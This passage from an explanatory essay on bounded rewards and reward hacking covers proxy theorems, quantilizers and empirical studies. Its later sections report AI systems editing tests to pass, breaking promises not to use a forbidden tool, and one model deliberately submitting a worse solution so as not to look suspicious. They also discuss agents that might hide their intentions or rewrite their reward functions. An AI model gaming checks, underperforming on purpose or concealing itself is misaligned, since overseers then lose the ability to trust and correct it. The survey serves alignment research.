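| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under the proxy is the worst policy under the true reward. The reward at the goal is still 20 times the reward at the intermediate state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the intermediate state has the same effect. Dividing all the rewards by 20 would fit them between −0.05 and 1 without changing which policy is best.

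Such a mistake can arise when a reward model learns from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A reward model fitted on the assumption that people choose what they enjoy now will give vegetables a high reward in both cases. In the three-state task, the expected future benefit of being in the intermediate state rather than the common state is about 18.6, almost as high as the 19.8 for the goal. The paper proves that if people choose between single steps according to this kind of long-term value, the standard fitting method learns that value as the reward, apart from a constant. With ε = 0.01, maximizing that reward leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01.

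Even partial confusion of reward with value can make staying in the intermediate state optimal. If the proxy is a weighted average of true reward and long-term value, a weight of just over 6 percent on value is enough. The task is this sensitive because the agent cannot visit the rewarding state often and can remain in a state that is unpleasant but useful. The theorems about bad outcomes cover only this example, and the researchers expect their exact definition of confusion to be too restrictive for real settings.

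### Proxies that are safe to improve

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) calls a proxy unhackable if a policy with a higher expected proxy return never has a lower expected true return. In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is imperfect, because it ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot chooses a fixed set of rooms.

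This second proxy fails once the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns a lower proxy reward of 0.9 but a higher true reward of 1.9. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Average rewards in such tasks already lie within a finite range, so a bound does not help. The criterion is very strict, however, because even a loss of 0.001 in true reward counts as hacking, just as a disaster does.

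Cross and colleagues study when a proxy is catastrophic, meaning that optimizing it without limit drives the expected true value down to that of the worst state. In all their results the true value is bounded, so rare states of enormous value cannot cause the failure.

Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People prefer both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train, and if both turn, they crash. The proxy matches people's preferences in three of the four states.

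| State | Value to people | Value under the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The crash only needs the highest proxy value to be chosen, so a margin of 0.1 is enough. The damage also grows with the strength of optimization. One optimizer in the paper takes a starting distribution over states, multiplies each probability by exp(k × proxy value), and rescales. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/k has the same form. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the average value to people is 0.5. It falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50.

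If people rate no state as perfect, meaning a value of 1, then a proxy in any finite world can be catastrophic with a single error. Training could rule this out only by guaranteeing a proxy that is correct about every state. Twenty switches with two positions each have about a million configurations, and checking 10,000 of them at random has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a single error. If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. If half of the million configurations are perfect, that means more than 500,000 errors.

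For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist however strict the training guarantee is. Their proxy matches the true value almost everywhere but adds a thin spike at the worst state. They also consider proxies that include everything people care about but weight it differently. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant, and its reward rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the agent does best by serving as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely. This kind of error seems easy for a designer to make, unlike the spike.

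Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems prove bad proxies exist but do not show how often training would produce one. They call the spike construction unnatural and expect that, with a strong guarantee, the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may make an isolated spike improbable. Estimating that probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training produces, and Cross and colleagues do not assume one.

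### The information in a safe proxy

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues assume a probability distribution over true rewards and environments, with the true reward of every outcome between −1 and 1. They calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for an agent that maximizes the proxy to be safe.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe relative to two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from maximizing a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might turn the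 world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and varies little, and that the contemporary value is much higher. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires

information in bits ≥ D/p

where p measures how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about any one outcome, using the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with the safety threshold as its probability of "yes" and the other with the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

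Their simplified case shows why the division by p appears. Let 1 percent of outcomes be safe, with a reward of 1, and let the rest have a reward of 0. Sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups. The agent can reach only one group, and the designer does not know which. The agent does know, and picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For its choice to be safe 90 percent of the time, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about 900 of the 1,000 groups. Each group requires at least

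0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits

so the proxy needs about 5,500 bits in total. (For this to count as avoiding a catastrophe, at least 90 percent of policies must also be safe, so that a policy chosen at random usually does no harm.)

Clipping the proxy cannot solve this problem, because the clipped reward is computed from the original and so contains no more information about the true reward. A proxy with too little information to be safe under the theorem still has too little after clipping.

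The requirement can still be modest. If an agent could reach each outcome with a probability of only one in a billion, and 1 percent of outcomes were safe, the bound would be 5.5 billion bits, or about 700 megabytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The proxy would need to cover perhaps millions or billions of such outcomes, because the agent could not reach most of them.

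That estimate relies on the theorem's assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Real preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will also dislike another that begins a second later. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes with the same reward into cells and assumes that only the rewards of different cells are independent. It uses the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable.

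But a cell can be easy to reach even if every outcome in it is hard to reach. "The grid works normally all year" covers an immense number of possible logs. Nobody could bring about one particular log, down to the last customer message, yet the utility company can bring about some log in this cell almost every year. If p for the cell is 0.9, the bound from the example above shrinks to about 6 bits. However, people may not value every outcome in such a broad cell equally. For instance, the agent might have loosened the safety thresholds during a year without outages. The strength of the result depends on how finely one must divide outcomes to separate cases like these.

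The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, about an agent with limited optimizing power. The agent starts from the best policies that use no information and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from them. For any positive amount of information, some proxy optimized at some strength beats the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. It does not specify how strong the optimization should be, and the gain might be tiny.

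### What the models leave out

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, offer a way to judge models like these. They study the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test the usual argument for it:

- Human concepts such as "harm" must arise from the workings of the modeled world. A model in which an agent chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm" does not qualify.
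- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- The model must include an outcome that represents human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one realistic way around restrictions, for example because the restrictions are themselves part of the environment.

The railway model fails the first condition because it only lists four states and their values. The information theorem includes outcomes, their rewards and the policies that lead to them, but not how an agent would gain resources or what people would do in response. These models can show that errors in a proxy matter even when reward is bounded, but not that a real system would have the means to cause a disaster.

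The theorems also concern extreme optimization. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish the claim that disaster occurs in the limit from an estimate of how much optimization would cause it. None of the results described here gives such an estimate for a real system. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer chooses a final proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that designers could do better by updating the proxy as they watch the agent, but leave open how much this would help.

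### Reward hacking with pass-or-fail scores

Trained systems already exploit bounded scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior from researchers across machine learning. The cases include both bounded and unbounded scores, though the paper does not sort them that way.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets that reappear. An agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. A cap on the total score, or a reward only for winning, would have removed the advantage of circling forever.

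In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle on the lower levels. The environment records a success when the Oracle appears next to the player. Researchers trained an agent with the help of a reward model that had learned from a language model's judgments of progress, and were surprised when the agent succeeded in 40 percent of runs. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters look like random creatures. Sometimes a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because their method explored more widely and so reached rarer parts of the game.

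In one set of experiments in the strategy game StarCraft II, agents received reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies could regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again. In experiments without such extra rewards, agents no longer had this incentive to prolong the battle, but they learned to leave the area that the training program controlled instead of learning to fight. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought competently for them.

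A bounded evaluator can also make mistakes. Rainbow Teaming used an automated search to find prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. It scored each prompt by a classifier's estimated probability that the response was unsafe, which cannot exceed 1. The search found prompts that led the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled its archive. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to fool. Dharna and colleagues present these failures as a normal result of optimization.

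When the reward is 0 or 1, an agent tends to cheat only if cheating is more likely to earn the reward than doing the task, or if it discovers how to cheat before it learns to do the task. An agent that already completes the task every time gains nothing from cheating. Pass-or-fail rewards are therefore most vulnerable to cheating on difficult tasks, where honest attempts usually fail.

### Stopping at "good enough"

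If maximizing causes the problem, a designer might limit the optimization instead of the reward. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting the first option that is good enough "satisficing." A satisficing agent with a threshold of 0.95 would accept any plan whose expected reward is at least 0.95. It has no reason to prefer 0.999 to 0.99, so the argument that an agent must take over more resources to make its reward more certain no longer applies.

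Satisficing differs from clipping because an agent that receives a reward of 1 for making at least a million paperclips still maximizes the probability of doing so, whereas a satisficer treats all sufficiently probable plans as equal.

But a satisficer also has no reason to avoid the extreme plan. Taking control of every factory on Earth may reach the threshold too, and the rule does not rank a more modest plan above it. The choice depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds first. Bostrom points out that this might be the plan a maximizer would choose, because searching for the best plan is a natural way to find a good one. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the work, since that would probably meet the threshold. To exclude such plans, the designer needs a further rule about effects other than reward.

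Another option is to reward the agent for keeping a quantity within a target range, as with the thermostat that earns 1 within two degrees of 70°F. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the temperature to an extreme. Adding target ranges for energy use and spending to the reward can discourage extremes in those too. The BioBlue experiments test whether language models keep to goals of this kind.

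A target can nevertheless encourage an agent to eliminate uncertainty. Suppose it has to make 100 paperclips and loses (x − 100)² if it makes x. The expected loss is

E[(x − 100)²] = (E[x] − 100)² + Var(x)

where Var(x) is the variance of the number from the agent's point of view. Even if the expected number is exactly 100, the agent can reduce its loss by becoming more certain of the count. With a standard deviation of 0.1 the loss is 0.01, and a maximizer would use free resources to remove it. A flat range has the same weakness, because the agent can make it more probable that the quantity, or the sensor's reading of it, stays inside.

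### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes an agent that chooses at random among good actions instead of taking the best one. The designer supplies a fraction q and a trusted distribution P over actions, for example an estimate of what a competent person might do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together have probability q under P, and samples from them in proportion to P. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the top tenth of what the person might have done.

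This produces a guarantee about costs that the designer forgot to include in the reward. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

for every action. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability.) Now let c(a) be the true expected cost of each action, which must not be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

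E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a) = (1/q) E_P[c]

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If q = 0.1 and the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly, and individual costs can be arbitrarily large as long as their average under the trusted distribution is finite. For example, the 0.001 might come from an action with a probability of one in a million and a cost of 1,000. Even if the reward ranks this action first, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, whereas a maximizer would always take it.

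The same applies to the railway with a million configurations. If they are equally likely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the falsely rated crash with probability 1 in 100,000. For this reason, Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers as a possible way to limit optimization. Only the actions' ranking affects the choice, so a false value of a billion would do no more damage than a false value of 1.

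The quantilizer also limits each action more strictly than a KL penalty does. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can make a rare, extreme response millions of times as common with almost no KL penalty, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make no response more than ten times as common. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. The chance that an action appears among n samples is at most n × P(a), so the chosen action's expected cost is at most n times that of the trusted distribution.

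Under the requirement that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, no policy achieves a higher expected reward than the quantilizer. It raises the probability of the best actions to this limit and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. But this may not be enough for a hard task. Suppose that only one in a million of the plans in the trusted distribution would cure a disease, and that the reward ranks this plan first. If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the designer faces this choice:

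| q | Chance of choosing the cure | Highest possible expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | certain | 1,000 |

The quantilizer in the last row is effectively a maximizer. The guarantee is weakest where people would most want superhuman performance, because a cautious quantilizer almost never takes an action that people almost never take.

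Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 successive steps separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans restores the factor of ten, but the agent then selects only once. Running many copies is also a problem if their actions interact. A thousand programs selling shares at the same moment may cause a crash even if one selling alone would do no harm, so the harm from an action is no longer the same as when one person takes it.

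The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. If people's ordinary behavior already carries a serious risk, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. A model that imitates people may assign dangerous actions a higher probability than people do. If the loss exceeds t with probability 1/t for every t above 1, its average is infinite and the guarantee provides no finite bound. Records of past behavior may not reveal this.

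## Whether a trained agent pursues the reward

An agent has a reason to cover the camera that reads the magic box only if it is trying to get reward. Covering the camera wouldn't help an agent that has learned to raise the number on the box itself. Training adjusts a policy to earn more reward on the runs sampled in training. It doesn't follow that the policy represents reward at all, or that the agent would choose more reward when reward conflicts with something else it has learned to do.

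### What training leaves open

REINFORCE uses reward only to weight its updates. Suppose a trading program's reward is its profit, which has no upper limit, and its largest profit during training is $40,000. A second program starts with the same parameters, receives the same market data and uses the same random numbers, but its developer caps the reward at $50,000. The two programs receive identical updates and become identical networks. The missing upper limit therefore had no influence on whatever the first network pursues.

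A bounded reward can also produce an agent that never stops. Suppose an agent has 50 steps to collect coins and receives a reward of 1 if it ends with at least ten. A policy that always heads for the nearest coin earns the maximum, but a policy that collects ten coins and then waits does too, so both get the same reward. In a run of 5,000 steps, the first policy would keep collecting coins to the end.

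*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that has to handle many different inputs may do better by searching for good answers than by memorizing one for each situation. Researchers call such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level, whether or not the coin was there. The training reward was clear, but it did not determine what the agent learned to do.

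### "Reward is not the optimization target"

The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), in which Turner argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents for which reward is the main goal. Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Because this definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

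In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each reward causes an update that strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the agent learns that the button causes the updates. It can then predict that if it pressed the button, it would press it more often in the future. But its decisions so far have depended on trash, so this prediction gives it no reason to press the button. Turner answers those who expect thoughts about reward to develop anyway by saying that an agent trained in a blue room could equally develop thoughts about blue walls.

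Turner does not rule out reward optimizers. If someone buys pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought is reinforced along with the other thoughts that led to the purchase. An agent that already makes some decisions by predicting reward can therefore come to make more of them that way. Turner expects this to produce a secondary, weaker interest in reward.

Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm finds the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent learns the consequences of every action. Such an agent would travel across the world for an extremely rewarding drug. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and people who have never tried the drug don't organize their lives around it.

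In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. The essay also mentions two complications for language models. Turner had not analyzed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. He also thought that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, because such reasoning helps in every task, while each task-specific skill helps in only a few.

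### Selection for high scores

A common reply is that training favors whatever scores higher, so it should favor agents that pursue the score. A commenter on Turner's essay makes a similar objection, that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

Turner answers that the same argument would imply that people mostly pursue leaving descendants, because evolution selected for that, yet people mostly pursue other things. He also considers an agent that receives reward if and only if it reaches a goal, where the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

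This answer works as long as the reward always matches the task, but real graders do not guarantee that. Suppose a grader judges 98 percent of tasks as the developer would and gets the rest wrong. A policy that does what the developer wants receives an average reward of 0.98, while a policy that predicts what the grader will reward, and does that, receives 1. Training then favors the second policy, if training ever produces it.

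Training might instead produce a policy that does the tasks properly and has memorized a few exploits for the remaining 2 percent. That policy also earns a reward of 1, without any general concern for reward. Memorizing exploits is easy if the graders make only one or two kinds of mistake. With hundreds of different graders, it may be simpler to learn to work out what each one checks. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to push policies toward this, because it scores well in many environments. So the selection argument depends on how varied and how faulty the graders are, which differs between training runs.

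### Agents that plan

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that future agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Their rewards would come from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would select and combine these quantities according to the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the network over time. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

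Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with the prediction but argues that the steering plan would fail. One of his objections is ordinary reward hacking. The agent could force the user to exercise, or take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker.

His other objection is that planning agents choose by imagining the results of possible plans and comparing them using a learned value function. The reward function is used only after the agent has carried out a plan, to correct the value function. So Byrnes, like Turner, does not expect the trained agent to pursue the reward as such. But Turner's agent repeats what earlier updates strengthened, while a planner searches for whatever its value function rates highest, including plans it has never tried.

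The step tracker shows how this can make a bound ineffective. Suppose the reward rises in proportion to the number of steps, up to a cap of 10,000 a day. During training the user walks between 2,000 and 9,000 steps a day, so the value function learns a straight line. The paint shaker would register 200,000 steps. Its reward would be the same as for 10,000 steps, but a value function that extends the line rates it 25 times as highly as a walk of 8,000 steps. The agent prefers the shaker because its value function did not learn the cap.

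Trying the shaker once would correct this mistake. Byrnes is concerned about plans that would be corrected too late, such as copying the agent to another computer or rewriting the reward function. He compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but it conflicts with their learned values. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

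Developers currently deal with bad behavior by switching the agent off, changing its reward or environment, and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents plan well enough to anticipate the intervention and hide their intentions. He also claims that such agents would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die, because nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an agent care about others as most people do. That is a forecast about agents that don't yet exist, and he supports it by argument and analogy with people.

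Byrnes does not extend his argument to current language models, because he thinks they owe most of their abilities to pretraining, where they learn to reproduce human behavior without needing a motive to do so. He adds that callous behavior has become somewhat more common as reinforcement learning contributes more. A language model that writes out several plans and picks one also does some of the searching Byrnes describes, so Turner's argument, which is limited to agents that don't plan, may not apply to it.

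### BioBlue

Language models can also behave like maximizers when their instructions tell them not to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations that reward moderation. Each model did ten 100-step runs on each benchmark. At each step, it received the current quantities as text, responded with one or two whole numbers and then received its reward. Its prompt included instructions to learn from the results and "optimise for the best rewards".

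| Environment | Task | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One homeostatic target | Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two homeostatic targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models often drove one quantity far above its target |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two stocks, each worth less as it grows | Both models often put everything into one stock |
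| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Haiku too much |

In the diminishing-returns task, results improved when the prompt stated that balancing the two stocks was beneficial, but some runs still failed. The failures usually began after the model had performed well for a while, long before its context window was full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They call the failures frequent or systematic, note that some runs succeeded to the end, and have published the logs. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a related post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages hide the failures because the failures begin at different steps and can affect either quantity. This is a good reason not to average the runs, but the researchers could still have counted how many failed. The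 post adds that a model that starts to fail usually does not recover.

In one run with two homeostatic targets, GPT-4o mini had let quantity B rise to 301 above its target by step 30. It then consumed 15 units of B, followed by 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was consuming 325 at a time, and B was 10,984 above its target. Quantity A stayed within 10 of its target in the published excerpts of that run. In a diminishing-returns run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began by splitting evenly, 5 and 5. It moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and eventually reached 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end. The final totals were 125 and 1,105, while an even split would have given about 615 each.

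The models were not maximizing the reward in these runs, although their behavior looks like runaway optimization. The reward for a homeostatic quantity falls as the quantity moves away from its target, so each extra unit of B made the reported reward worse. A model pursuing that reward would have stopped. The experiment shows that a bounded, clearly stated objective does not guarantee moderate behavior, but it gives no evidence that these models seek reward.

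### Self-imitation and other explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have fallen back on an assumption from training that more is always better. The later abstract of *BioBlue* instead favors the hypothesis that a model increasingly bases its next move on the pattern of its recent moves rather than on the original instructions.

The published runs fit this hypothesis well. The supply of B was unlimited, so a model maximizing B could have requested a million units at once and had no reason to add exactly 5 each time. A model trained to predict text, however, would readily continue the series 15, 20, 25. The move from an even split to 0 and 10 also went in steps of one and stopped where the numbers could go no further. In a third run, which the researchers describe as having no pattern, the model's consumption of B fell one unit at a time from 10 to 3 over eight steps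 near the end.

Self-imitation doesn't explain why the models mostly succeeded with a single target, which the abstract calls an open question. Another of the researchers' hypotheses, that training may add up different objectives linearly, might help explain it. A linear sum gives no reason to balance the objectives. If two stocks are worth a + b, splitting 10 units evenly gives 10, the same as putting them all into one. If each stock is instead worth the square root of its size, the even split gives about 4.5 and putting everything into one gives about 3.2. A habit learned from linear sums could explain the neglect of one stock, but not the consumption of B far beyond its target.

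Their last hypothesis is that long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal activations towards erratic behavior. They compare this to human fatigue but warn against taking the comparison literally.

The simplified text format probably contributed too. The models answered in bare numbers, so each run filled the context with figures and no written reasoning, which makes it easy to continue a pattern. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models handled a single target in the same format. The rules also made overshooting hard to correct. Consumption could not be negative, so after an overshoot the model had to consume nothing and wait for random changes to bring the quantity down. This partly explains why runs did not recover, but not why the models kept consuming.

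According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the models did not strictly need the message history for these tasks. Repeating the runs without it would test self-imitation directly, because a model that cannot see its earlier moves cannot continue their pattern. Comparing pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning would test whether that training encourages the assumption that more is better. The first version of the study suggested that the models' mechanisms were biased towards unbounded, single-objective behavior. The revised version presents the results as evidence about behavior over long interactions and makes no claim about mechanisms. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current systems.

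### What reward hacking teaches a model

A model that learns to cheat on tests during training may learn only how to pass those tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles set as programming tasks, let models edit both their solutions and the tests. Models that could solve the puzzles stopped solving them and exploited the tests instead. The paper attributes this to the incentives in an imperfect proxy reward and distinguishes it from deliberate deception. It leaves open whether the habit spreads beyond code. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid games for language models, similarly concludes that hacking results from optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not from particular training choices.

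Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training prompt permits the exploit, so using it no longer conflicts with the instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, models trained this way can still generalize in undesirable ways.

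*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a model's beliefs about reward hacking can protect it against emergent misalignment. The researchers took 103 programming problems and made their test cases incorrect, so that a correct program fails. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing the expected outputs into the code. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these problems with GRPO and used a version without the loopholes as a control. Some models had previously been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The researchers repeated training four or five times per condition and concluded that the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

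If models misbehaved more widely only because they hacked while believing it was wrong, the documents should have helped. They didn't, which is evidence against that explanation, unless the models could repeat the documents' claims without acting on them.

Emergent misalignment also differs from pursuing reward. A model that gives a hostile answer in an ordinary conversation does not get a higher score for it. Training may have made the model more willing to break rules in general, or it may have taught the model to seek the grader's approval. The two explanations predict different behavior if the model comes to believe that the grader wants something else.

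### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues tested this prediction in a collaboration between the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be any automated process that scores the model's outputs.

Asking a model whether it pursues reward, or describing a grader in the prompt, is unreliable because a capable model may recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should follow the user's preferences because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos.

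In one version, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other version reverses the preferences. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each version, using about 20 million tokens per copy, and compare how often the copies use list comprehensions. The conflict between the preferences matters because when the documents described only one authority's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others shared it.

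The researchers measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 70 percent counts as 0.85 and a rise from 79 to 99 percent as 3.3, so the measure still registers changes in a habit that was already very common.

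To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority in every case. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

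They then applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader over each other authority grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

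This comparison would still be valid if the method favored the grader by a constant amount, because the bias would affect all checkpoints equally. A bias that grew with capability would be more serious. The researchers examined several such possibilities, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found that none explained the results.

Another experiment used a preference with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a programming task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

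| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before any fine-tuning as it did in the first version, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise 91 percent of the time, although the task remained unfinished and leadership wanted it done. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which would take reward without the completed task. The match is imperfect because a model trained on human writing has other reasons to keep a promise, and documents about honesty may have made those reasons more prominent.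 The early checkpoint kept its promise 76 percent of the time in the honesty version, but its behavior changed far less between the two versions. The late checkpoint also reacted more strongly in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Learning to cheat on particular tests made both models more responsive to graders in tasks that involved no cheating.

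The documents failed in *Shallow Beliefs*, which raises a doubt about any method that relies on implanted beliefs. If a model knows the documents' claims but doesn't act on them, the test will miss reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled the documents in some environments. But a shallow belief would not explain a 78-point difference, so the doubt applies mainly when a test finds little or no effect.

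### Attention to the grader and appetite for reward

Højmark and colleagues collect other signs that current models keep track of graders. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it score well. These findings go beyond what Turner considered likely for simpler agents, and they come from the kind of system he had not analyzed.

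A model that represents a grader could still have any of several aims. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The test by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish these cases, because both models would follow the grader while it has power over them. They would differ once it lost that power. In one case, Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple score maximizer would not have given up part of its score to avoid attention.

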